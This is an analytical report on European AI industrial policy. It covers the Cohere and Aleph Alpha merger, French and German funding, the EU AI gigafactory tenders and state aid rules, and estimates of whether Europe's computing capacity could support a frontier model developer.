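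In September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI, including other developers' models. This was a reasonable choice for a company with much less money than its American competitors, but Mistral faced the same competitors and kept training large models. By September 2025, investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, while Aleph Alpha's valuation had stalled. Andrulis was forced out shortly before the deal with Cohere.

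#### The merger with Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, trains its own language models and sells them only to companies and governments. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10% (Mukherjee and Ersen, Reuters, 2026).

Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha agreed merger terms on 16 September. The combined company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Heidelberg will remain a main research site. Public statements don't make clear whether the merger has legally closed.

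The companies' announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), called the deal an alliance. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, a report from the German news agency dpa, calls it effectively a takeover. The 90–10 split, the name and the choice of Cohere's Aidan Gomez as chief executive support dpa's description.

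On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a new funding round, led by the Schwarz Group. Cohere hopes to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (€4.7 billion) at a valuation of about €23.9 billion. Other investors include Nvidia and the Canadian government. Sacra, which publishes data on private companies, notes that Cohere hasn't disclosed how much it has raised so far.

The Schwarz Group had promised €500 million in April. If all of that bought ordinary shares at the new valuation, the group would get about 2% of Cohere. It also gets part of the 10% for Aleph Alpha's shareholders, and may have invested more than it promised. On these figures, it is an influential shareholder but far from a controlling one. It could have more power as a customer and computing supplier than as an owner.

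Aleph Alpha still develops models. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, which Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) describes as a specialised language model for public administration and industry. That fits the strategy the company adopted in 2024.

Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to be a frontier developer about 18 months before the companies announced the merger, so Germany didn't lose one in the deal. The merger does give Germany a share in Cohere, which Gomez told dpa intends to keep up with the best large language models. Cohere hasn't caught up yet, since Mistral's Large 4 ranked ahead of its models in October's independent tests. If Cohere reaches the frontier, it will be at least as much a Canadian developer as a German one.

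### Does Germany back a frontier laboratory?

Germany mainly backs computing sites and industrial uses of AI. Its €20 million for Soofi is less than a tenth of what German governments are paying towards JUPITER alone. The closest thing to direct support for frontier laboratories is the Next Frontier AI competition run by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. It offers up to €125 million to European teams that want to develop new kinds of AI. This could help a laboratory get started, but it is far too little to pay for frontier training by current methods, especially when split among several teams.

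The government has also supported the Cohere merger. Wildberger said it would create a "global AI champion", and Berlin plans to become an anchor customer and to favour sovereign AI in public procurement, according to The Decoder. That would make Cohere a national champion by section 1's definition, although Germany would share it with Canada. A government contract can give a developer steady income, but Berlin hasn't announced how much it will buy.

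The government argues for concentrating on industry because Germany's manufacturers have machines, engineering data and customers that American AI companies lack. On this view, Germany may gain more from applying AI in factories than from trying to build another chatbot. Companies bought all of the Munich site's capacity within nine months, which gives the argument some support.

The usual objection to relying on foreign models is dependence. heise compares AI to cloud computing, where many European companies ended up only using core technology developed abroad. A manufacturer that runs an American model in a Munich data centre keeps its data in Germany, but still depends on the model's developer for access and an acceptable price. Jörg Bienert, who heads the association's Center of Sovereign AI and coordinates Soofi, calls this dependence dangerous. He told Ermisch that losing access to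 Anthropic's strongest model in June 2026 had been a wake-up call.

Soofi is the government's partial answer to this problem, because nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. But the same is true of every open-weight model, including Qwen, which scores higher, and Mistral's Large 4, which is far larger. Large 4 didn't exist when heise described the lack of a big European base model in 2025. The remaining case for Soofi is that companies can inspect its training data, run it cheaply and expect good German. Ermisch adds that users of DeepSeek can't know what its developers have censored. These are good reasons to have Soofi for contracts, technical manuals and official letters, but they don't help a company that needs the most capable model available.

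Germany's approach also leaves it reliant on Nvidia, an American company that supplies the chips for JUPITER and Munich, the architecture and training software for Soofi, and some of Cohere's capital. More data centres in Germany will give a future frontier developer somewhere to train, but the government has so far put little money into creating such a developer.

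## Do French and German projects feed the EU programme or compete with it?

French and German projects partly feed the EU programme and partly compete with it, but most of the money stays outside it. France has promised €100 million for a gigafactory in France, and Germany would normally owe €200 million for one in Germany. The biggest projects in the two countries, Mistral's data centres and the Schwarz Group's site at Lübbenau, are going ahead whatever happens in the EU tender. They will also sell computing to many of the customers that the gigafactories need.

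### How national money enters the programme

Eighteen EU countries have signed the joint purchase agreement with EuroHPC. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists them by lot:

| | Lot 1 (four sites) | Lot 2 (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hosts | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
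| Other contributors | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | None |

If no country gets more than one site, one of the five possible hosts in Lot 1 and two of the five in Lot 2 will miss out. Spain and Portugal have planned a joint project, which would improve Germany's odds.

A government owes its matching contribution only if a site on its territory wins, according to answers EuroHPC JU published before the tender. A country without a winning site can buy computing time at one elsewhere, but doesn't have to. If a project has sites in several countries, each government has to support only the site on its own territory. German matching money would therefore go to a French gigafactory only if Berlin chose to spend it there.

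The EU's half is pooled because it comes from the common budget. Germany supplies over a fifth of what member states pay into that budget, and France about a sixth. On that basis, the €1 billion the EU has set aside for the first phase includes more than €200 million from Germany and around €170 million from France. Both countries will pay this even if all their bids lose.

Governments have struggled to find the matching money in time. EAIF (2026), an AI industry association, warned in March that the deadlines were a significant challenge, particularly for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets. The Council of the EU (2025) tried to help by letting governments use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and its regional funds. That helps Italy, Spain and Poland more than France or Germany, which received much less from these funds relative to their economies.

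### What have France and Germany promised?

As soon as the tender opened, France promised to order €100 million worth of computing from whichever project in France wins, for use by public administrations, including research and hospitals. This is the minimum for a Lot 1 site. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* notes that the money comes on top of France's own AI programmes.

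The €100 million comes to €20 million a year over five years. At section 2's illustrative price of €2 an hour, that would keep about 1,100 H100-equivalents running continuously, less than 2% of the capacity Mistral is buying with its March 2026 loan. France has said it will look for other European partners to add to this.

Germany signed up for Lot 2, where the matching contribution for one site is €200 million in the first phase. Other states can pay part of this contribution. At the same price, €200 million would keep about 2,300 H100-equivalents running. Germany's half of JUPITER already gives it about five times that many.

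EuroHPC JU will pay a fixed amount for each site or 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, whichever is lower. The host country only has to match that payment, so France or Germany could pay less than the fixed amount. The French site would need about €590 million of equipment in the first phase to get the full amount, and a German one about €1.2 billion. Mistral borrowed €722 million for chips that count as 63,000 H100-equivalents. A Lot 2 consortium that builds only the required 40,000 could therefore spend well under €1.2 billion, which would reduce both the EU and national payments.

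The table compares these sums with what the two countries spend on other AI computing and models.

| Public spending | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Matching contribution for one gigafactory, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| National half of the largest EuroHPC machine | At least €275 million, with partner countries (Alice Recoque) | €250 million (JUPITER) |
| National supercomputers | €40 million (Jean Zay extension) | €250 million (Blue Lion) |
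| Smaller grants | €20 million (cloud and AI services) | €20 million (Soofi) |

The French grant in the last row went to Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, Vates and the CEA. Loupia reports in *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance* (2026) that the five have until the end of 2028 to build a French cloud and AI service for sensitive data. EuroHPC wants the gigafactories to offer public administrations a similar service, so France is paying for both. The duplication is cheap at €20 million, and it gives ministries a fallback if the gigafactory opens late.

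### Who plans to bid?

At least two groups want to build a gigafactory in France, and at least four have shown interest in building one in Germany.

| Group | Main partners | Site | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AION (France) | Scaleway, Bull, SiPearl, Hugging Face, GENCI, Inria | Several clusters | Preparing a bid in June 2026 |
| ÆTHER (France) | SiPearl, 2CRSi, Axelera | Two campuses near Strasbourg | Negotiating for the sites in July 2026 |
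| Deutsche Telekom | Talks with the Canadian investor Brookfield | Bavaria preferred | No investment decision by November 2026 |
| Schwarz Digits | Reports of a joint bid with Telekom | Not announced | Competing for funding in July 2026 |
| Hochtief | Lost Vodafone and Ionos | Not announced | Unclear whether it will continue |
| Blue Swan (Germany) | State of Bavaria, Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Investa | Former barracks near Schweinfurt | Unclear |

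#### The French groups

Scaleway, the cloud company of the telecoms group Iliad, leads AION. AION's partners include Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open models, and two public bodies, the supercomputing agency GENCI and the computer science institute Inria. Mistral isn't listed as a main partner, but it could still become a customer or supply models for the finished AI services that public buyers will get from the project.

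Accounts of AION's size differ by a factor of five. Dosi (2026), in *Gigafactory IA in Europa*, describes a gigafactory of 1 gigawatt, while other accounts put the goal at 200 megawatts (MW) and 288,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure is more plausible for a site that must open within 18 months of signing. Even 288,000 H100-equivalents is almost four times what Lot 1 requires, and EU funding doesn't increase with size, so private investors would have to pay for nearly all of the difference.

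ÆTHER wants to use more European hardware. ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reports that ÆTHER plans to use chips from the Dutch company Axelera and France's SiPearl. SiPearl designs general-purpose processors, and Axelera's chips are for running trained models. A site that mainly used these chips could serve hospitals and ministries well, but would need other chips to train a large model.

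The two groups are competing for the same €100 million, yet SiPearl has joined both. Bull, the French supercomputer maker that the state agreed to buy from Atos in 2025, is also pursuing projects outside France. *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that Bull has signed a memorandum with the Czech operator ČRA for a gigafactory in the Czech Republic, after an earlier move in Finland. France, Finland and the Czech Republic are all in Lot 1, so Bull could gain even if France loses.

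#### The German groups

The federal government wants at least one gigafactory in Germany, but it can't tell companies to form a single bid. Telekom and the Schwarz Group have been described at different times as partners and as rivals, and they could still bid together.

Hochtief, a construction company from Essen, was preparing its own bid in October. On 3 December the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left Hochtief's planned consortium, according to Unternehmen-Heute. Handelsblatt cited three insiders, and none of the three companies would comment. Hochtief probably needs replacements quickly, because a builder without a telecoms or cloud partner would struggle to meet the tender's requirements for running AI services.

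Hochtief's majority owner, the Spanish construction group ACS, is also part of a Spanish consortium bidding in the same lot. The other members are the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models to make them cheaper to run. Lot 2 has three sites available, so both bids could win. If Hochtief withdraws, ACS would remain in the competition through the Spanish bid.

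### Lot 2 is still open

In late November EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 2 bids from 3 December to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports. Nobody outside the process can therefore say yet who has bid. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027.

This was the second extension for Lot 2. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the first, which moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, came after EuroHPC had received no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC told bidders that it would disregard everything already in its system, including finished tenders, and that they would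 have to resubmit through new links.

The late November extension is more worrying. It came within days of the deadline, and the reason given was that bidders weren't ready. Lot 1 was delayed because governments hadn't finished their budgets, so its delay is weak evidence about private investors. Lot 2's delay suggests that companies are having trouble putting together partners, customers and money, and the departures from Hochtief's group fit that explanation.

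### Are Telekom's objections right?

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said on 9 November that he was "somewhat disappointed" by the EU tender. According to Bernhard, he had two complaints. The first was that public buyers were originally going to use 30% to 35% of a site, but this referred only to the computing part, so the real figure would be 10% to 15% at most. The second was that operators would have to hold 60% of their capacity for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle, and he said his investors couldn't finance that.

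#### The 10% to 15%

The original 30% to 35% almost certainly comes from adding the EU's 17% to the host country's 17%. Those are shares of the equipment's cost, and the corresponding share of computing hours is smaller.

Suppose the equipment costs €1 billion and the operator needs another €1 billion over five years for the building, electricity, staff, interest and profit, for a total of €2 billion in revenue. The public buyers pay at most €340 million, or 17% of that revenue, and would get at most 17% of the computing time if everyone pays the same price. The public share would fall to 15% if the operator needed about €2.3 billion, and to 10% if it needed €3.4 billion.

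At €2 an hour, the public payments for a first-phase Lot 2 site of the minimum size would buy about 11% of its time, so Höttges's range is plausible, if slightly pessimistic. The small public share isn't a mistake in the tender, since EuroHPC describes governments as one anchor customer in a project that private industry leads. EuroHPC also can't raise the 17% limit itself, because it is set in the Council's regulation.

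#### The 60%

The second complaint looks wrong. The 60% figure for Lot 2 in EuroHPC's tender specifications is only the share of the public buyers' own computing time that goes to hardware and development tools.

For example, if public buyers purchase 15% of a site's time, 9% of the site goes to hardware and tools and 6% to finished services. The operator can sell the other 85% to anyone who passes the security screening. On Höttges's reading, the operator would have to keep 60% of the site free, even though governments would pay for a quarter of that or less. No bank would lend on those terms, and such a rule would also defeat EuroHPC's plan to attract private anchor customers.

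The tender's model contract could in principle add a separate reserve, but that would conflict with the specifications. The confusion may come from the clause on exceptionally heavy work. An operator might worry about keeping capacity free for such requests, but a best-efforts promise doesn't oblige it to leave chips idle. Bernhard also reports the 60% complaint in indirect speech, so Höttges may have put it more carefully.

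Höttges had a reason to complain loudly, because Telekom was still deciding whether to invest and better terms would be worth a lot of money to it. He said that Germany absolutely needed a gigafactory but Telekom didn't, and that Telekom would build one if it could make money. His more convincing point is that public purchases leave most of the site's capacity to be sold to other customers. Germany could help by buying more computing time itself, although state aid rules would apply to the extra purchase.

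### Why buying computing is easier than subsidising a champion

EU law bans most national subsidies that favour particular companies, to stop governments from outbidding one another for industry. Public support counts as state aid if it meets all of these conditions:

- The government is responsible for the decision, and the money is public.
- The company gets an advantage that it couldn't have obtained on the market.
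- The support favours some companies or industries over others.
- It could distort competition and affect trade between EU countries.

A government must normally notify the Commission and wait for its approval before giving state aid. Small sums and many research grants are exempt. A company that receives unlawful aid usually has to pay it back with interest.

If France wanted to give Mistral €100 million to train its next model, the grant would count as state aid. France would need to fit it into an exemption or persuade the Commission that the project needed the money and that the benefits outweighed the harm to competitors. Competitors such as Domyn or Aleph Alpha could object to the grant.

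If France instead bought €100 million of computing time from Mistral at the price a private customer would pay, Mistral would gain no advantage, so the purchase would not be aid. Governments usually show that a price is fair by holding an open competition. The same principle applies to investment, and Bpifrance's purchase of shares in Mistral probably isn't aid because private investors supplied nearly all the money in the same rounds.

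The gigafactory programme uses two legal arguments. EuroHPC buys through an open tender, which should produce a market price, and it keeps national governments out of choosing the winner so that nobody can attribute the support to them. In its pre-tender answers, EuroHPC wrote that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids and shouldn't discuss future bids with particular consortia. It also warned that a government would weaken the argument by agreeing to fund only projects located entirely in its own country.

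National representatives sit on EuroHPC's Governing Board, which makes the final award, so this separation is not complete. The argument holds if the board simply approves the experts' ranking, but it would be much weaker if governments bargained over the list so that each got a site.

The market-price argument is also weaker if only one consortium bids for a site, because the tender then gives little evidence of what a competitive price would be. Section 2's price formula could leave public buyers paying above the market rate later, but this is less of a problem because the Commission judges a purchase by what a sensible private buyer would have agreed to at the time of signing.

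EuroHPC's tender caps national commitments for a site at the amount the EU pays. A government can pay for additional computing time, but the part above the EU's contribution has to comply with state aid rules. Germany could use this route to answer Höttges, but it would have to show that it needed the extra computing and was paying a market price, or get the Commission's approval.

Bavaria is in a more delicate position because it leads Blue Swan. Any money it invests is public, so it would have to invest on terms that a private investor would accept, or notify the Commission of the aid. Bidders also have to declare large payments from governments outside the EU, so the Commission can check whether a foreign state is subsidising a bid, for instance through an investor.

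### Competing for customers, chips and power

If governments buy about a sixth of a gigafactory's time, the operator has to sell the rest. French and German companies already sell similar computing to similar customers. Mistral has signed up ASML, Capgemini and others for around five years, Telekom serves German manufacturers from Munich, and the Schwarz Group is building 200 MW at Lübbenau. A shipping company committed to Mistral until 2031 has less reason to sign with AION.

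The private plans are very large compared with the EU's. Each full-size gigafactory in Lot 1 needs at least 120 MW, and each one in Lot 2 at least 150 MW. The minimum for all seven is:

(4 × 120) + (3 × 150) = 930 MW

The French company Mistral aims to have up to 1,000 MW of AI computing capacity in Europe by 2030. Most of the money for this isn't in place yet, but the same is true of the gigafactories' second phase. If both plans succeed, Mistral alone will run about as much AI computing as the whole EU programme requires.

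Competition for customers matters less if demand keeps growing. Telekom's sold-out Munich site suggests there may be enough demand for everyone, but a gigafactory is many times larger and would be harder to fill. Chip supply could also be a constraint. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help winning consortia get hardware, according to El Derecho. The letters don't guarantee delivery, and Mistral and the Schwarz Group will be ordering from some of the same suppliers.

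National projects can also help the EU programme. A company that already has a building, a grid connection and paying customers can open a gigafactory within 18 months much more easily than a new consortium. If the Schwarz Group entered Lübbenau in the tender, it would bring a site already under construction.

That would help the timetable, but the EU would be paying for computing time at a data centre that would have been built anyway. Researchers and small firms would benefit from the free hours, but Europe's total computing capacity would grow by less than the headline figures unless the public contract led the Schwarz Group to install more chips or install them sooner. The EU's money would add more capacity at a site that can't go ahead without it, though such a site is also more likely to fail.

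### What have France and Germany done together?

France and Germany have made several joint announcements about AI but have built little computing together outside EuroHPC. They hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, where President Macron and Chancellor Merz set up a joint task force to report in 2026. Companies promised more than €12 billion of investment. The Schwarz Group's €11 billion for Lübbenau, announced the same week, probably made up most of that.

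In the most concrete plan from Berlin, the French and German governments wanted Mistral and SAP, the German business software company, to develop AI tools for civil servants in both countries. The governments aimed to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. It is unclear whether they have signed it or bought anything under it.

Mistral's best-known German deals are with companies. In February 2025 it agreed to develop defence AI with Helsing, a Munich start-up, and SAP offers Mistral's models to its customers. These deals give Mistral revenue and users in Germany but don't make it a joint Franco-German champion.

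Since the Berlin summit, the German government has backed Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha and plans to buy from the combined company, which competes directly with Mistral for government contracts. Germany has clearly not decided to back Mistral alone, though it may still buy from both companies, which would be sensible if it wants to avoid depending on one supplier.

A joint Franco-German gigafactory also looks unlikely, because each host has to commit its own money, and France signed up for Lot 1 while Germany signed up for Lot 2. The tender does allow cross-border projects, and ÆTHER's proposed sites near Strasbourg are close to Germany.

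The JUPITER supercomputer is the best example of the two countries building something together. Eviden, the French company whose supercomputer business is now called Bull, built it with Germany's ParTec. EuroHPC chose the two companies through a tender and shared the cost with Germany, so the cooperation didn't need a special agreement between Paris and Berlin.

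## Could any European developer reach the frontier with this computing power?

A European developer probably couldn't reach the frontier with the gigafactories alone. With a full-size site to itself, it could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest publicly known, in about five months. But full-size sites are unlikely before 2029, and by then the leaders will probably be training on a much larger scale. Mistral has a better chance with its own data centres, though it has far less money than the companies it would need to catch up with.

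### Seven gigafactories and one American data centre

The seven full-size gigafactories must together have at least 930 MW of power for computing. Colossus 2, a single site belonging to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, but by November a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW.

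Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW. Even the low figure is about five times the 150 MW minimum for a full-size Lot 2 gigafactory. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, more than twice the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories.

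The first phase is much smaller. EuroHPC JU suggests 15–30 MW for each Lot 1 site and 20–50 MW for each Lot 2 site, or 120–270 MW in total.

Chip numbers lead to a similar comparison. The gigafactories' full-size minimums add up to 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five American-owned developers were already using in December 2025:

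| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together, the seven gigafactories would therefore have about as much computing power in 2029 as the smallest of these developers had at the end of 2025. Seven operators would control it and sell most of it to other customers.

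The two sets of figures also use different units, because EuroHPC's conversion favours newer chips. If the gigafactories used Nvidia's GB300 chips, counting by 16-bit speed would reduce the 600,000 figure to about 330,000.

Bidders may, however, build more than the minimum. By EuroHPC's count, Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel should fit about 63,000 H100-equivalents into 44 MW. At that density, 930 MW would hold about 1.3 million. Private customers would have to pay for nearly all the extra chips.

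### How long would a large training run take?

The standard estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the active parameters, as in section 5's estimate for Soofi S.

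Take a model with 400 billion parameters that uses all of them, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The table assumes 40% efficiency, as in section 1, and that each H100-equivalent trains as fast as an H100. The last three columns correspond to JUPITER, a first-phase Lot 2 site and a full-size Lot 2 site.

| Training run | Operations | On 24,000 | On 40,000 | On 100,000 |
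|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^25 | 58 days | 35 days | 14 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 603 days | 362 days | 145 days |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 16.5 years | 9.9 years | 4 years |

The method fits at least one known case reasonably well. In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 26 million H100-hours at 40% efficiency, and Meta reported 31 million.

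The 400-billion-parameter run would use about a tenth of the computing power of Grok 4's, and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. Developers now publish so little about their training that outsiders can't tell how large the biggest runs of late 2026 are. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known. If the long-term trend of fivefold growth a year has continued since Grok 4's release, the biggest run by the end of 2026 would be about ten times the size of Grok 4's, so the table includes a row for that size.

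The gigafactories' late opening makes the comparison worse. Suppose growth in training compute has halved since mid-2025, to 2.5 times a year. The largest run in early 2029 would then use about 25 times as much compute as Grok 4, and a full Lot 2 site would need almost ten years to match it. A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But with each extra month, the developer's chips and methods age while competitors start new runs with better ones.

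### A whole site, a tenth of one, or time at several

A developer with a tenth of a full Lot 2 site would have 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 139 days, which is slow but manageable. Repeating Grok 4's training would take four years, and the resulting model would be outdated by then.

The public share is even smaller in the first phase. At section 2's illustrative price of €2 an hour, the EU and the host state would buy about 2,700 H100-equivalents for training and development at a Lot 2 site. If they gave all of that to one developer, the 400-billion-parameter run would take 17 months and leave none of those hours for universities or small firms. More realistically, a developer would sign a commercial contract, in competition with American cloud companies. Industrial Info Resources noted that the Commission hadn't said how much capacity the sites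 would keep for European users.

Computing time split across several sites is less useful than the same number of hours at one site. When training a 400-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, the chips exchange about 800 gigabytes of results after every step. If 100,000 H100-equivalents process 16 million tokens per step, each step takes about a second. Sending 800 gigabytes between two sites over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 64 seconds, so the chips would sit idle more than 98% of the time.

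A fibre link a hundred times as fast would cut the transfer to under a second, but somebody would have to build and pay for it. Alternatively, each site could train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the developer combines the copies. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. If the sites exchanged results every 500 steps, they would lose only about a tenth of their time, even on the slower connection. However, published tests have mostly used much smaller models, and gigafactories with different operators and chips would be harder to coordinate than one company's sites.

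The tender reduces this problem within a single project. If a gigafactory has several sites in one country, the EU buys computing hours only at the largest site. Projects that cover several countries still split the hours between those countries.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power because the model has to attempt each task many times. Chips are also less efficient at this stage because the model writes one token at a time. Mistral spent three extra weeks on reinforcement learning for Large 4.

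Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said this is because developers want to be sure they have the right method before they commit to a long and expensive run.

Then there are customers to serve. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and running its products.

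If a European developer rented a full Lot 2 site for a year and divided its time as OpenAI does, half would go to serving customers and more than a quarter to experiments, leaving less than 91 days for final training. Training Grok 4 there would take 145 days. A developer that released its model's weights and let others serve it could have up to 182 days for final training, enough for one run of that size.

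Large training runs also need people who have done them before. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would have almost 50 interruptions a day, and an inexperienced team could easily lose weeks. Experienced people are expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each several times what Germany has given the Soofi project.

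A developer with free computing hours also has to pay for data. Much of the text comes from the public web, but the developer still has to license archives, clean what it collects and build thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Good text is especially scarce in the smaller European languages.

### Can Mistral afford it?

Mistral could pay for one very large training run. At €2 an hour, the 400-billion-parameter run would cost about €67 million. A repeat of Grok 4 would cost about €690 million, less than a quarter of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026. Anthropic's comments suggest that these prices are realistic. According to Epoch AI, the company indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At €2 an hour, the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the model's training took would cost €47 million.

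A run ten times the size of Grok 4 would cost about €6.9 billion, more than all the shares Mistral has ever sold.

The gap is wider still in total spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Mistral's five main funding rounds and its March loan total about $7.4 billion, which would have covered less than ten weeks of that spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise over several years for all seven gigafactories would cover about eight months of OpenAI's spending at that rate.

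The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral because much of the American spending goes on serving paying customers. Both American companies also rent most of their computing, while Mistral will still own its chips in a few years. But if half of OpenAI's budget goes to research, as it did in 2025, that is $25 billion a year.

Mistral could now easily afford the $433 million that Anthropic spent on computing in 2023. Its current funding would have made it a serious competitor three years ago, but the leaders' budgets have since grown much faster than its own.

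Mistral's best route to the frontier is probably its plan for up to 1,000 MW of computing capacity across Europe by 2030. That is about the current size of the New Carlisle site, and Mistral would decide how to use it. But Mistral hasn't secured most of the money, and Microsoft and other customers will take part of the capacity.

### American chips and American permission

Almost all of the computing in the French, German and EU plans depends on American-designed chips, so the US government can decide whether Europe gets more of them. The Commission's letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm give the gigafactories three possible suppliers, which helps if one has a shortage or raises its prices. The letters don't protect against a US export ban, because all three companies have to follow American law.

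The letters follow from the EU's trade deal with the United States. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its security rules for the technology with American ones. In return, the United States said it would try to make such exports easier. A supplier still can't promise an export licence, because it doesn't control whether one is granted.

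The United States has already come close to limiting these sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-class chips each through 2027, with exceptions for approved buyers. The rule exempted France, Germany and some other EU countries, but not Poland, Portugal, Greece or the Czech Republic, which are all now possible gigafactory hosts. A full-size site in any of these four would have exceeded the basic cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

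Chips already in Europe would keep working after a ban, though operators would soon run short of spare parts. A ban would do the most damage if it came between a gigafactory's two phases. If the United States refused licences in 2028, a Lot 2 gigafactory would be stuck at about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and there would be little to buy with the EU money for the second phase.

Europe has some influence, since ASML has no competitor in machines for printing the most advanced chips. Both sides would lose a great deal from a complete ban, so one is unlikely. Delays, conditions or limits on the newest chips are more plausible.

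European chips are a long-term answer at best, since neither Axelera's nor SiPearl's could replace Nvidia's for a large training run.

### The target of 15% of the world's computing

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and chair of Siemens' supervisory board, proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Europe's share is now under 5%, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Snabe delivered his recommendations four months early because AI was advancing quickly, and warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to build momentum.

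The target isn't EU policy. Snabe's blueprint is non-binding and open for comments until 22 January 2027 (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026), and the Commission has promised to review it (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). In September, a group outside the Commission, including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, proposed the same 15% (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026).

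How much computing power Europe would need for a 15% share depends on how fast everyone else builds. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table starts from the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and shows how much Europe would need at the start of 2030 if the total grew at that rate, more slowly, or not at all.

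| Growth of the world total per year | World total, January 2030 | Europe's 15% | Seven gigafactories as a share of Europe's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million | 2.25 million | 27% |
| 1.5 times | 76 million | 11 million | 5% |
| 2.5 times | 586 million | 88 million | 0.7% |

Growth of 2.5 times a year until 2030 would need enormous amounts of power and money, so the last row is probably too high. But even in the middle row, gigafactories of the minimum size would cover only a twentieth of the target. Private companies would have to build nearly all the rest, and many of them would be American.

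A 15% share also wouldn't guarantee a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, so Snabe wants the whole of Europe to reach roughly the share one American company already had. OpenAI can direct its computing power towards one research programme, while Europe's would be spread over cloud companies, manufacturers, universities and governments, and some of it would run American developers' models.

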